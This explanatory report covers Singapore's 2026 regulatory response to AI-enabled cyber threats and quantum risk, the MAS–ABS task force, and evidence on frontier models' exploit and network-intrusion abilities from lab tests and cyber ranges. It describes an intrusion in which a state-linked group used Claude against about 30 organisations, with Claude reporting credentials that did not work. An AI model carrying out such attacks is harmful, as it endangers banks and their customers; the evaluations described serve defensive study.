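# Singapore's 2026 warning on AI and quantum risks to finance: the task force and what banks are asked to do

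## What MAS announced in July 2026 and whom it binds

On 28 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, released its annual report. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told the press conference that advances in AI and quantum computing were adding to the dangers financial institutions face. In *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*, Chia (2026) named three threats: scams that AI makes more persuasive, cyberattacks that use AI to find a way into systems, and quantum computers that may one day break the encryption banks rely on. On the same day, MAS and the banks' industry body, the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce, or ACT (MAS and ABS, 2026).

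Most of the speech covered other subjects, such as inflation, the exchange rate and MAS's own profit of S$20.0 billion. It also contained a second warning about AI, this one about the investment boom, which Tan (2026) put at the top of the Business Times report, *MAS chief flags AI investment boom as key risk*. Chia pointed out that firms connected with AI made up around 40% of the market value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares. They also accounted for about half of new investment-grade bonds in the United States and 87% of new venture capital. If those firms cut their spending sharply, growth would weaken and losses could spread through share, credit and loan markets. This could reduce the value of what banks own and lend against. The security measures Chia announced don't address that risk, so banks have to manage it by other means.

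### The three threats and MAS's answer to each

Scams come first in the speech. Phishing tricks people into handing over a password or approving a payment. With AI, a fraudster can tailor the message to each victim, or imitate a known face or voice, at scale. MAS will review how well banks' fraud-detection models work and how well they use AI. It is also working with five banks, the police and GovTech, the government's technology agency, to test whether pooled data helps AI models catch more scam payments.

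AI-enabled cyberattacks can exploit vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as showing one customer's records to another. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, often a short program. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker writes a patch, and every bank that runs the software then has to test and install it. Until a bank has finished, an attacker with an exploit can get in. The worst case is a zero-day, in which attackers learn of the flaw before the maker has had time to fix it, so there is no patch to install.

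Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chia says they find more vulnerabilities, some of them in software and infrastructure that many institutions share, and cut the time from discovery to exploit "from weeks to days or even hours". Banks then have more patches to install and less time to test each one, and a hasty patch can itself take down a payment system. In response, MAS is asking for faster patching and requiring certain institutions to carry out AI-assisted red teaming. It says it will also ask those institutions for written assessments and action plans. Red teaming is an authorised simulated attack on one's own systems, and in AI-assisted red teaming, AI models help look for paths an intruder could take.

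Quantum computing instead threatens the mathematics behind secure communication. Public-key encryption lets two parties exchange protected messages without first sharing a secret. Each party publishes one of a pair of keys and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A related method produces digital signatures, which let a bank check that a payment instruction came from the customer or institution named on it.

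The scheme's security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the published key contains a number N, the product of two large prime numbers p and q. Anyone who can find p and q from N can work out the private key. An ordinary computer can multiply the two primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets it factor N in any useful time when N has about 600 digits, as it commonly does. A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, which lets it solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps. Factoring is one of them, and the mathematician Peter Shor published an efficient quantum method for it in 1994. The remaining obstacle is building a quantum computer large and reliable enough to use this method on real keys.

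Chia described the technology as still in development and the risk as medium-term, but argued for starting now because replacing encryption takes a long time. MAS will therefore set milestones and timelines for the move to quantum-safe methods, which cryptographers believe will resist a large quantum computer. It wants institutions to complete the move before the end of the decade.

### The task force does not cover quantum computing

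The new task force covers only AI. The joint release from MAS and ABS presents it as a response to frontier AI and does not mention quantum computing. All of its work, from sharing experience to running trials and drafting guidance, concerns AI. Xinhua's *Singapore sets up AI taskforce to bolster financial sector against cyber threats* (2026) described it the same way. Chia introduced the task force while discussing AI-enabled cyber threats, and only then turned to quantum computing and a separate set of supervisory expectations. The headline of CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) could suggest that the task force handles both technologies, because it continues "forms task force to prepare defences". The headline is compressed rather than wrong, and CNA's summary line below it mentions the supervisory expectations.

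A bank team planning to replace vulnerable encryption has no reason to wait for guidance from ACT, because ACT's published remit does not cover that subject. It is less clear whether the remit covers scams. The release refers broadly to AI-enabled threats but does not mention scams, and the scam projects that Chia described involve the police and GovTech, neither of which is listed as a member of ACT.

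The "ABS-ACT" Chia referred to and the "ACT" in the release are the same body. The announcement came on 28 July, but the members, who come from MAS, ABS, three local banks and three market or payment operators, had been meeting since May.

### Whom MAS regulates

The CMS law firm guide *Financial services in Singapore* calls MAS the country's sole financial services regulator, whereas in many countries banks answer to one authority and insurers or stock exchanges to another. MAS administers the Acts that govern the sector, so banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies all take their rules from it. MAS calls all of them financial institutions, or FIs.

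Singapore's financial sector is large for a city-state. Firms there managed S$6.7 trillion for their clients at the end of 2025, up 10.1% in a year, according to Chia. Insurers held another S$493.5 billion in assets, and currency trading averaged S$1.6 trillion a day. Goh (2026), in *Singapore’s financial sector grew 4.3% in 2025*, put financial services at 14% of the country's gross domestic product. None of these figures measures what a cyberattack could cost. Assets under management are mostly claims on companies and governments, and they would still exist after an outage. Currency trading is more relevant to resilience because it is a daily flow, and a failure at a shared system would immediately interrupt some of it. In a little over four trading days, it matches the total that Singapore's fund managers look after.

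Both MAS and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) have a say over banks' cyber defences. CSA oversees critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on, across 11 sectors, including banking and finance. A large bank can expect to hear from both agencies about the same systems, as happened in May.

### Which measures have legal force

Chia spoke of an advisory, a requirement, supervisory expectations, Guidelines and Notices. These differ a good deal in law, and a compliance officer has to tell them apart.

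MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010) distinguishes regulation from supervision. Regulation means making rules, particularly legally enforceable ones, through legislation, regulations, directions and notices. Supervision means monitoring and assessing an individual institution's risks, finances, governance, controls and compliance. "Supervisory expectations" fall under supervision. They describe what MAS's supervisors will look for, but the phrase alone does not establish whether breaking them is against the law.

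Whether MAS's requests bind banks depends on the type of instrument that contains them. MAS's classification is roughly as follows. Acts of Parliament and their subsidiary legislation have the force of law. Directions are also binding, and MAS can make it a criminal offence to contravene one. A direction to a whole class of institutions is usually a Notice, and a direction to a single institution is usually a Directive. Guidelines set out principles or best practice. An institution that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but how well it follows them can affect how risky MAS judges it to be. Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* describes Guidelines the same way. MAS sends or publishes circulars for information, and they have no legal effect. The classification has no "advisory" category.

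MAS has used more than one of these forms to set out supervisory expectations. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) reported that MAS had put its expectations on AI risk management into Guidelines, to be met by 7 October 2027. For quantum computing, MAS's *Consultation Paper on Quantum-Safe Migration Guidance and Timelines for the Financial Sector* (2026) proposes a Circular containing expectations and indicative milestones. Although the quantum deadlines sounded firm in July, they would have no legal effect of their own, going by MAS's classification.

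The table sets out the measures in the speech on this basis.

| Measure | Addressed to | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory on cyber defences, April | FIs in general | Advisory | A call to act, outside MAS's classification |
| AI-assisted red teaming, from 1 July | "Key FIs" | Chia called it a requirement and did not name the instrument | Binding if it is a Notice or a Directive |
| Cyber risk assessments and action plans, due "soon" | "Key FIs" | Supervisory expectations; Chia did not name the instrument | Depends on the instrument |
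| Quantum-safe migration | FIs in general | Proposed Circular | None of its own |
| Changes to the Technology Risk Management Notices | The classes that each Notice specifies | Notices, under consultation in July | Binding once in force |
| Operational and third-party risk | FIs in general | Guidelines, on which MAS consulted in March | Not binding, but can affect MAS's risk assessment |
| Review of fraud-detection models | Banks | Supervision | No new rule |
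| ACT's guidance | The industry | Industry guidance | Not in itself an MAS instrument |

The proposed changes to the Technology Risk Management Notices have the clearest legal force of the measures, though the headlines left them out. They would require sound practice in managing IT assets, planning capacity, monitoring systems and security, and backing up and recovering data. These practices are not new, but an institution cannot patch its software quickly, even with AI tools, if it does not know which software it runs.

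Although a circular has no legal effect, an institution cannot safely ignore it. If MAS's supervisors visit a bank and find that it has not listed where it uses encryption, they can take that into account when they assess its risk management. *Tenets of Effective Regulation* defends MAS's freedom to set higher requirements for a particular institution where its circumstances justify them. A voluntary request may also become compulsory under statute. Section 3 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022, headed "Power to issue directions to financial institutions" in the copy on LawPlayer, lets MAS request information from institutions and make recommendations to them where it thinks the public interest calls for it.

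### Who the "key FIs" are

The red-teaming requirement and the coming action plans are the two most demanding items on the AI side, and both apply to "key FIs". Chia did not define the term in the speech. It could mean, for example, the largest banks, the owners of critical information infrastructure, or institutions on a list that MAS keeps for its own purposes. Chia described the members of ACT as people from "major FIs" but did not equate the two groups, so "key FIs" may not mean the institutions represented on ACT.

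Chia describes the April advisory and the quantum expectations as being for "FIs", without any qualifier, and the consultation on quantum migration likewise refers to financial institutions in Singapore generally. A small payment company should therefore assume that the quantum work concerns it, even though the red-teaming requirement may not. In April MAS was "calling on" institutions to act, but on 1 July it "introduced a new requirement", which sounds like a direction. An institution need not rely on that inference from wording, because a Notice specifies the class it binds and a Directive goes to the institution concerned. A firm that has received no Directive and finds no Notice that fits can ask its supervisors at MAS.

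### How the measures built up, April to December 2026

By the time Chia spoke in July, MAS had been pressing institutions on AI-enabled attacks for about three months. It began with the April advisory, in which it asked for quicker patching and wider use of AI in defence. Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, reported on 6 May that MAS and the heads of major financial institutions had met to discuss the threat. Oh gave neither the date of the meeting nor any decision from it, so the report shows how seriously MAS took the threat but not that the banks committed to anything.

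The immediate cause of the alarm was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could reportedly find zero-day vulnerabilities on its own and chain them into working exploits. On 5 May members of Parliament asked whether the government had access to Mythos, and whether AI-enabled attacks were a new kind of systemic risk, one that can bring down a whole financial system rather than a single firm. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state for digital development, replied that the government had no access and knew of no local bank that did. Tan said the danger amplified an existing systemic risk rather than creating a new kind, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and was more widely available.

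That answer helps explain why, in Chia's account, the April advisory asked institutions to make wider use of *available* advanced models to look for their own vulnerabilities. As far as the government knew, Singapore's banks could not get the model that had caused the worry, so MAS wanted them to start with the ones they could get.

Also on 5 May, CSA wrote to the boards and senior leaders of all owners of critical information infrastructure. David Koh, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, warned that the assumptions behind their controls and incident plans might no longer hold. CSA urged boards to commission a review of whether risk assessments properly accounted for AI-enabled threats, whether the organisation could see all its critical systems and its dependence on suppliers, and whether it fixed flaws and responded to incidents fast enough. It also asked them to look at how the organisation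 governed its own AI tools and where AI could strengthen its defences. If a review found gaps, management was to draw up a plan to close them.

The assessments and action plans that Chia promised in July are similar to what the CSA letter asked for. A bank whose board took that letter seriously should already have much of the material. The difference is that key FIs will have to submit theirs to MAS, which will review them critically.

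The main dates are these:

- April: MAS issues its advisory on strengthening cyber defences.
- May: ACT's members begin to meet.
- 5 May: CSA writes to the boards of infrastructure owners, and Tan Kiat How answers questions in Parliament.
- 6 May: the Business Times reports the meeting between MAS and the chief executives.
- June: MAS announces plans for a Future of Finance Institute to speed up the use of new technology in finance.
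- 1 July: MAS introduces the requirement for AI-assisted red teaming.
- 28 July: Chia gives the annual report speech, and MAS and ABS announce ACT.
- 7 October: CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports Guidelines on institutions' own use of AI.
- 3 November: the Future of Finance Institute has started work, reports Tan (2026), in *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*.
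- By 6 November: MAS opens its consultation on the quantum-safe migration Circular.
- 18 November: Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, announces three national AI missions for finance, one of them on preventing financial crime.
- 31 December: the last day on which MAS can issue the quantum expectations and still keep to Chia's "later this year".

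## How well the evidence supports the warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks

MAS's demands on banks over AI-enabled attacks rest on Chia's claims that frontier models find more vulnerabilities, including in shared software, and that they cut the time between discovery and exploit from weeks to days or hours. Chia cited no data for either claim. Published evidence supports the first well. Laboratory tests support the second, but data from real attacks are less clear. Hardly any of the evidence comes from a network as well defended as a large bank's.

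### More flaws, many of them in shared software

Much of the early evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that members of Parliament asked about in May. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a month of tests. The researchers gave the model a program's source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model then worked alone, reading the code, running the program and checking its guesses. Another copy of the model screened out reports that were wrong or trivial.

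Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, working from flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times, though many of those successful attempts may have used the same flaw.

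Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and in April outsiders could check little of what it said. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so the researchers withheld most details. They published digital fingerprints of some withheld reports so that readers can later confirm the reports existed. The researchers reported thousands of high- and critical-severity findings. Outside contractors had examined 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so those 198 may not be typical of the rest.

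Anthropic held the model back from general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access to organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. JPMorganChase was the only bank. Banks outside the project still receive patches to install for the flaws the partners find and fix.

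By the autumn, the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month and large technology providers were patching hundreds in one update, according to Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, so it is a good example of the shared software Chia described. The kernel count runs high, however, because the project assigns a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security.

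Many of these flaws would be of little use against a bank. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Bank staff still have to check whether each flaw in the bank's systems could be exploited, so even harmless findings take up their time.

### From patch to exploit in hours, in the laboratory

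"Discovery to exploit" can refer to two intervals. One begins when attackers find a zero-day, a flaw the software maker doesn't know about, and defenders can't see that it has begun. The other begins when the software maker releases a patch, because the patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw was. A public flaw that many users haven't yet patched is called an N-day. Faster patching helps against N-days but not against zero-days.

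In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models could exploit N-days. For comparison, they cited the WannaCry malware of 2017, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

One experiment tested AI models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised an answer. Each model received what an attacker could have obtained on the day of the patch, which did not include the source code. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system through 18 of the flaws, all within six hours. It used eight of them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.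 It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, the first in just under an hour and the whole set in about 12 hours.

Companies install patches much more slowly than that. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. A bank on that schedule could face a working exploit for more than a week before its last machines were patched.

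The experiment covered only part of an attack. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox exploits ran against the browser's code engine alone. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In June, the strong results came almost entirely from a restricted model. Even with its safeguards off, Opus 4.8, which was on general release, built two Firefox exploits and did not gain full control through any of the Windows flaws.

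Microsoft rates how likely it thinks each flaw is to be exploited, and it had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Triggering a flaw falls short of exploiting it, but a bank that routinely postpones patches for flaws with these low ratings is relying on a judgement about human attackers.

### From one exploit to a whole network

An intruder who wants customer data or control of a payment system usually has to get through several machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether frontier models can do this without human help, using simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

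In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a cyber range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had deliberately left a route through it. AISI concluded only that the model could exploit "systems with weak security posture", and it advised organisations to attend to basics such as regular updates and access controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved a range, again one without active defences. A newer version of Mythos then cleared every range AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

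AISI spent five months building something harder. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices, had experts review the design and planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the results that AISI published on 1 December:

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
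|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time taken by the fastest run, which cost about $50. At the median cost per run, an attacker with the same model could try a hundred companies for about $17,000. Whether those attempts would succeed depends on how closely the test resembled a real target, and it differed in several ways.

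For a bank, the test's most important weakness is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the test therefore cannot show whether the model would have avoided detection, kept its access or done real damage. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a bank that monitors its systems around the clock a fair chance to step in. AISI had noted the same weakness in its earlier ranges, which also had no penalty for setting off alerts.

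A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately. The result still matters to banks, because an attacker can gain a foothold through a stolen password or a compromised supplier.

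AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse or limit help with hacking. A criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would face those safeguards, and OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. This protection may be temporary, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In July AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that the finding could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps.

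The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a different set of problems, some of which required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". So a model that passes Zero Energy every time can still fail most of the time against other difficult targets.

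### What attackers have done so far

Much of the fall in the time attackers take to exploit vulnerabilities came before frontier models had these abilities, which complicates Chia's second claim. Mandiant put the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation at 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and at five days for 2023, three years before the speech. Of the vulnerabilities that the security firm VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2025, attackers had exploited nearly a third on or before the day of public disclosure, so quick patching would not have stopped the earliest of those attacks.

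These measurements include only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit, so an average of five days does not mean that every flaw left unpatched for longer becomes dangerous. The further drop from days to hours is the part of Chia's claim that depends most on AI, and its best support is still the laboratory work by Xiao and colleagues.

For most of 2026, real attacks did not increase in line with the models' abilities. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also noted that models from four AI companies had reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In early November, British experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

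On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents in which attackers used AI agents with software designed for red teaming. The agency added that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. This fits with the earlier reports if AI was mainly helping attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The NCSC's account is good evidence that criminals have adopted AI, but it does not show that they are turning newly discovered weaknesses into exploits within hours.

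Anthropic disclosed the best-known documented case of an AI-run intrusion in November 2025. It said a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. The attackers succeeded against only a small number of targets, and some of the credentials Claude reported obtaining did not work. The case shows that AI-run attacks on financial firms have happened, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed, because an AI company sees the activity on its own service and only part of what happens on the targets' systems.

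Singapore also has a recent example of what skilled people can do. In February 2026 CSA disclosed a long espionage campaign by UNC3886, a group that Mandiant links to China, against the country's four main telecom operators: Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba. The group got into parts of their networks, in one case using a zero-day to get past a firewall, and took a small amount of technical data. Investigators found no sign that it had stolen customer records or interrupted services. CSA did not present the campaign as AI-driven.

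Telecom operators, like banks, run critical information infrastructure, so the case is a useful baseline. A capable and patient group could get past the defences of a major Singapore company without anything like Mythos. AI could increase the number of groups able to try. More than a hundred defenders from government agencies worked with the operators to contain the intruders, a kind of response that Zero Energy left out. A bank's losses depend heavily on that response, and none of AISI's published ranges has measured it.

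### Was Mythos part of a continuum or a break?

In his answer to Parliament in May, the minister Tan Kiat How made two arguments that are easy to confuse. He called Mythos "part of a continuum rather than a step change", which is a claim about what the models can do (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). His other argument, that AI amplifies an existing systemic risk, is about the danger to the financial system.

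AI's cyber capabilities arguably grew through progress across many models, with no single model decisive. GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos, and Tan Kiat How expected open-source models to catch up within months. He still took the danger seriously, saying that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from start to finish but that it was only a matter of time. AISI saw the new skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which every leading developer is pursuing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Mythos as part of an accelerating trend, noting that Opus 4.6 had been a marked jump in February, and still called for urgent action.

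In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called Mythos Preview "a step-change over previous frontier models" in developing exploits. They were most worried by its ability to combine partial results into a complete attack. Their best evidence is the Firefox result, where successes rose from two to 181 in a single model generation. A bank that had planned its defences around Opus 4.6 would have had little warning of this increase.

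AISI's trend data give this view some independent support. The institute measures cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the earlier rate, the length would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although it was unclear in May whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

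The December results make a one-time jump less likely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was already testing by September, solved it in every run it completed. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day the results came out.

Tests that a model either passes or fails can make steady progress look sudden, though. If an attack takes 30 consecutive steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p³⁰, which is about 4% when p is 0.90 and about 74% when p is 0.99. Real models can retry failed steps, so they don't follow this formula exactly, but the same effect may explain part of the change at Zero Energy. Irregular's graded results look less abrupt. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success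 rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones.

Tan Kiat How's second argument has held up better than the first. Even before AI could find flaws, one flaw in a common product could expose many banks at once. The attacks that the NCSC described in November relied on old weaknesses, and in its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026) the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals. An April essay from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026) argued that there was a new gap in the rules, because policy had concentrated on how financial institutions use AI themselves while the new threat came from elsewhere. MAS's measures since then have partly filled that gap.

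If the danger is an old one made worse, the familiar defences of patching, access control and monitoring are still the right ones for a bank to pay for. But because the models are changing quickly, a bank can't assume last year's pace of attack when it decides how fast those defences must work. A bank that set its patching deadlines in July based on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do would have needed to revisit them by the end of September.

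## What the task force is for and how to judge its work

ACT is where Singapore's banks are supposed to work together against AI-enabled attacks. MAS and ABS listed eight organisations with members on it: MAS and ABS themselves; the local banks DBS, OCBC and UOB; and three companies that run markets or payment systems, Singapore Exchange (SGX), Network for Electronic Transfers (NETS) and Banking Computer Services (BCS). ACT can't order a bank to do anything, so its value depends on whether banks use what it produces.

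### The systems that many banks share

BCS matters to nearly everyone who moves money in Singapore. According to its parent group, NETS, it operates FAST, which sends money between institutions almost instantly, as well as PayNow, cheque clearing and GIRO, a slower transfer service. In July ABS's *Fast and Secure Transfers* (2026) listed 32 banks and finance companies on FAST, one of them due to join in August, and seven other firms such as Wise. If FAST stopped, customers of all of them would lose instant transfers between institutions at the same time, however good their own bank's defences were. They could still use cheques, which take up to two business days, or eGIRO, which takes up to three. But BCS runs those too, so an intruder who got deep enough into the company might disable them along with FAST.

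NETS runs the network through which shops accept debit payments from customers of different banks. Chia said that since August 2025, customers have been able to keep making contactless debit payments, up to a limit, while their bank's system is down. That arrangement would be little help if NETS itself failed. NETS also owns BCS, which it bought with a sister company for S$38 million, according to Retail Banker International's *NETS snaps OCBC Bank's two payment services units*. The three operators on ACT therefore belong to two corporate groups.

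SGX runs the stock exchange, and its subsidiary, the Central Depository, completes the trades by working out who owes what, moving the shares and recording who owns them. Clearstream's *Operational Information* describes electronic settlement as mandatory for the securities the depository holds, so buyers and sellers can't use paper certificates instead. If the depository stopped, brokers and banks across the market would have trades they could not complete. MAS has a similar exposure because it operates MEPS+, the system for large transfers between banks.

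In October 2023, customers of DBS and Citi lost online services at the same time. MAS's preliminary finding, quoted in The Edge Singapore, was that a problem at a data centre both banks used had caused the outage. One of the banks told customers its systems had not been compromised, according to the South China Morning Post. An attacker who found a flaw in another system that banks share could cause a similar outage deliberately.

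### Why banks would do this work together

The most direct reason is that banks use the same software. When one bank finds a flaw in a product that twenty banks use, it can help the other nineteen protect themselves just by telling them.

Trials are another. Running the models is fairly cheap, as the OpenBSD search showed. The expensive part is a realistic test network, like AISI's Zero Energy, and skilled people to check the models' output. If ACT built one good imitation of a Singapore bank's network, every member could use it, and each further trial would cost much less.

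Banks also have lessons they would rather not share. A bank that discloses a near miss risks embarrassment and awkward questions, while its competitors get most of the benefit. An agreement that every bank will share can fix this, because each bank then learns about several near misses in return for disclosing one.

MAS's presence complicates this bargain because it supervises the same banks it wants to be frank. MAS and ABS did not explain in their release whether what a bank admits inside ACT could later count against it. Without assurance that it won't, a cautious bank might share its successes and leave out its failures, which are usually more useful to others. The compulsory AI-assisted red-teaming exercises may overcome some of this reluctance, since Chia promised that their lessons would go to the broader industry. Chia did not name ACT as the channel, though it is the obvious one.

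### What each workstream should produce

MAS and ABS gave ACT three areas of work, which they call industry collaboration, capability uplift and guidance development.

Industry collaboration means helping institutions share how they use AI in cybersecurity and putting them in touch with outside experts. Much of the output will be conversation, though a bank might also share something concrete, such as a rule for detecting a particular kind of intrusion. The users are the security teams that monitor networks and fix flaws. The time between one bank discovering a problem in a shared product and the others having a workaround in place is a better measure of this work than the number of meetings. If the others usually first hear of the problem when the vendor releases a patch, the collaboration has not helped them respond sooner.

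Capability uplift combines training with proof-of-concept trials, which are small tests of whether a tool works before anyone relies on it. Each trial should end in a report that helps a bank's technology chief decide whether to buy the tool. Smaller institutions have the most to gain because they are least able to pay for their own trials.

A useful trial report has to give the number of false alarms and missed flaws as well as successes. Testers can get these numbers by planting known flaws in a copy of a banking system and running the new tool alongside the bank's existing scanner. If the tool reports 500 flaws and only 50 are real, staff have to dismiss 450 false reports. At half an hour each, that takes 225 hours, or nearly six working weeks for one person. A bank might still want the tool if the 50 include flaws that nothing else found. The workstream has succeeded if banks adopt tools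 because of its trial results, or if they drop a bad tool and tell the rest of the industry why.

The trials' usefulness depends on which models ACT can get, because testing with a weaker model than the attackers' would make a bank's systems look safer than they are. ACT may be able to use some of the government's work. Oh reported that agencies were piloting AI tools for vulnerability and patch testing, and that the government would extend the tools to owners of critical information infrastructure when they were ready.

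Guidance is the easiest output to check for, because it is a document. ACT is supposed to write about new measures, controls and solutions to "detect, prevent and respond to" AI-enabled attacks, and any institution could use the result, including those with no seat on the task force. Publication alone would not show that it worked. ABS has already suggested some suitable measurements in its patching guide, *ABS Vulnerability Risk Management for the Financial Industry in Singapore* (2025). They include:

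- the median time to patch a system;
- the percentage of critical and high-severity patches applied within the deadline;
- the average age of vulnerabilities;
- the rate at which an institution closes vulnerabilities, compared with the rate at which new ones arrive.

These figures can be misleading because a bank that has become much more efficient may still see its backlog grow older if the number of patches doubles. It would be fairer to compare institutions that follow ACT's guidance with those that don't, since both face the same increase in patches. Even then, early adopters may have been better run to begin with. MAS is best placed to make this comparison because it can ask every institution for its numbers.

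The 2025 guide also leaves each institution to set its own patching timeline according to its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept. That made sense as general advice in 2025, but a bank now deciding whether to patch an internet-facing server within three days or three weeks needs more specific guidance. Providing it would be a good place for ACT to start.

### Who is missing

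Only three of the 32 banks and finance companies on the FAST list are named members of ACT. Foreign banks are represented indirectly through ABS. *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (Wee and Ngui, 2026) reports that ABS has more than 100 local and foreign members. ABS represents commercial and investment banking, so insurers and small payment firms may not have even indirect representation. MAS supervises them and could pass on ACT's findings. But advice that three large banks write for themselves may assume a round-the-clock security team, and a payment company with six engineers would have to work out which parts it can carry out.

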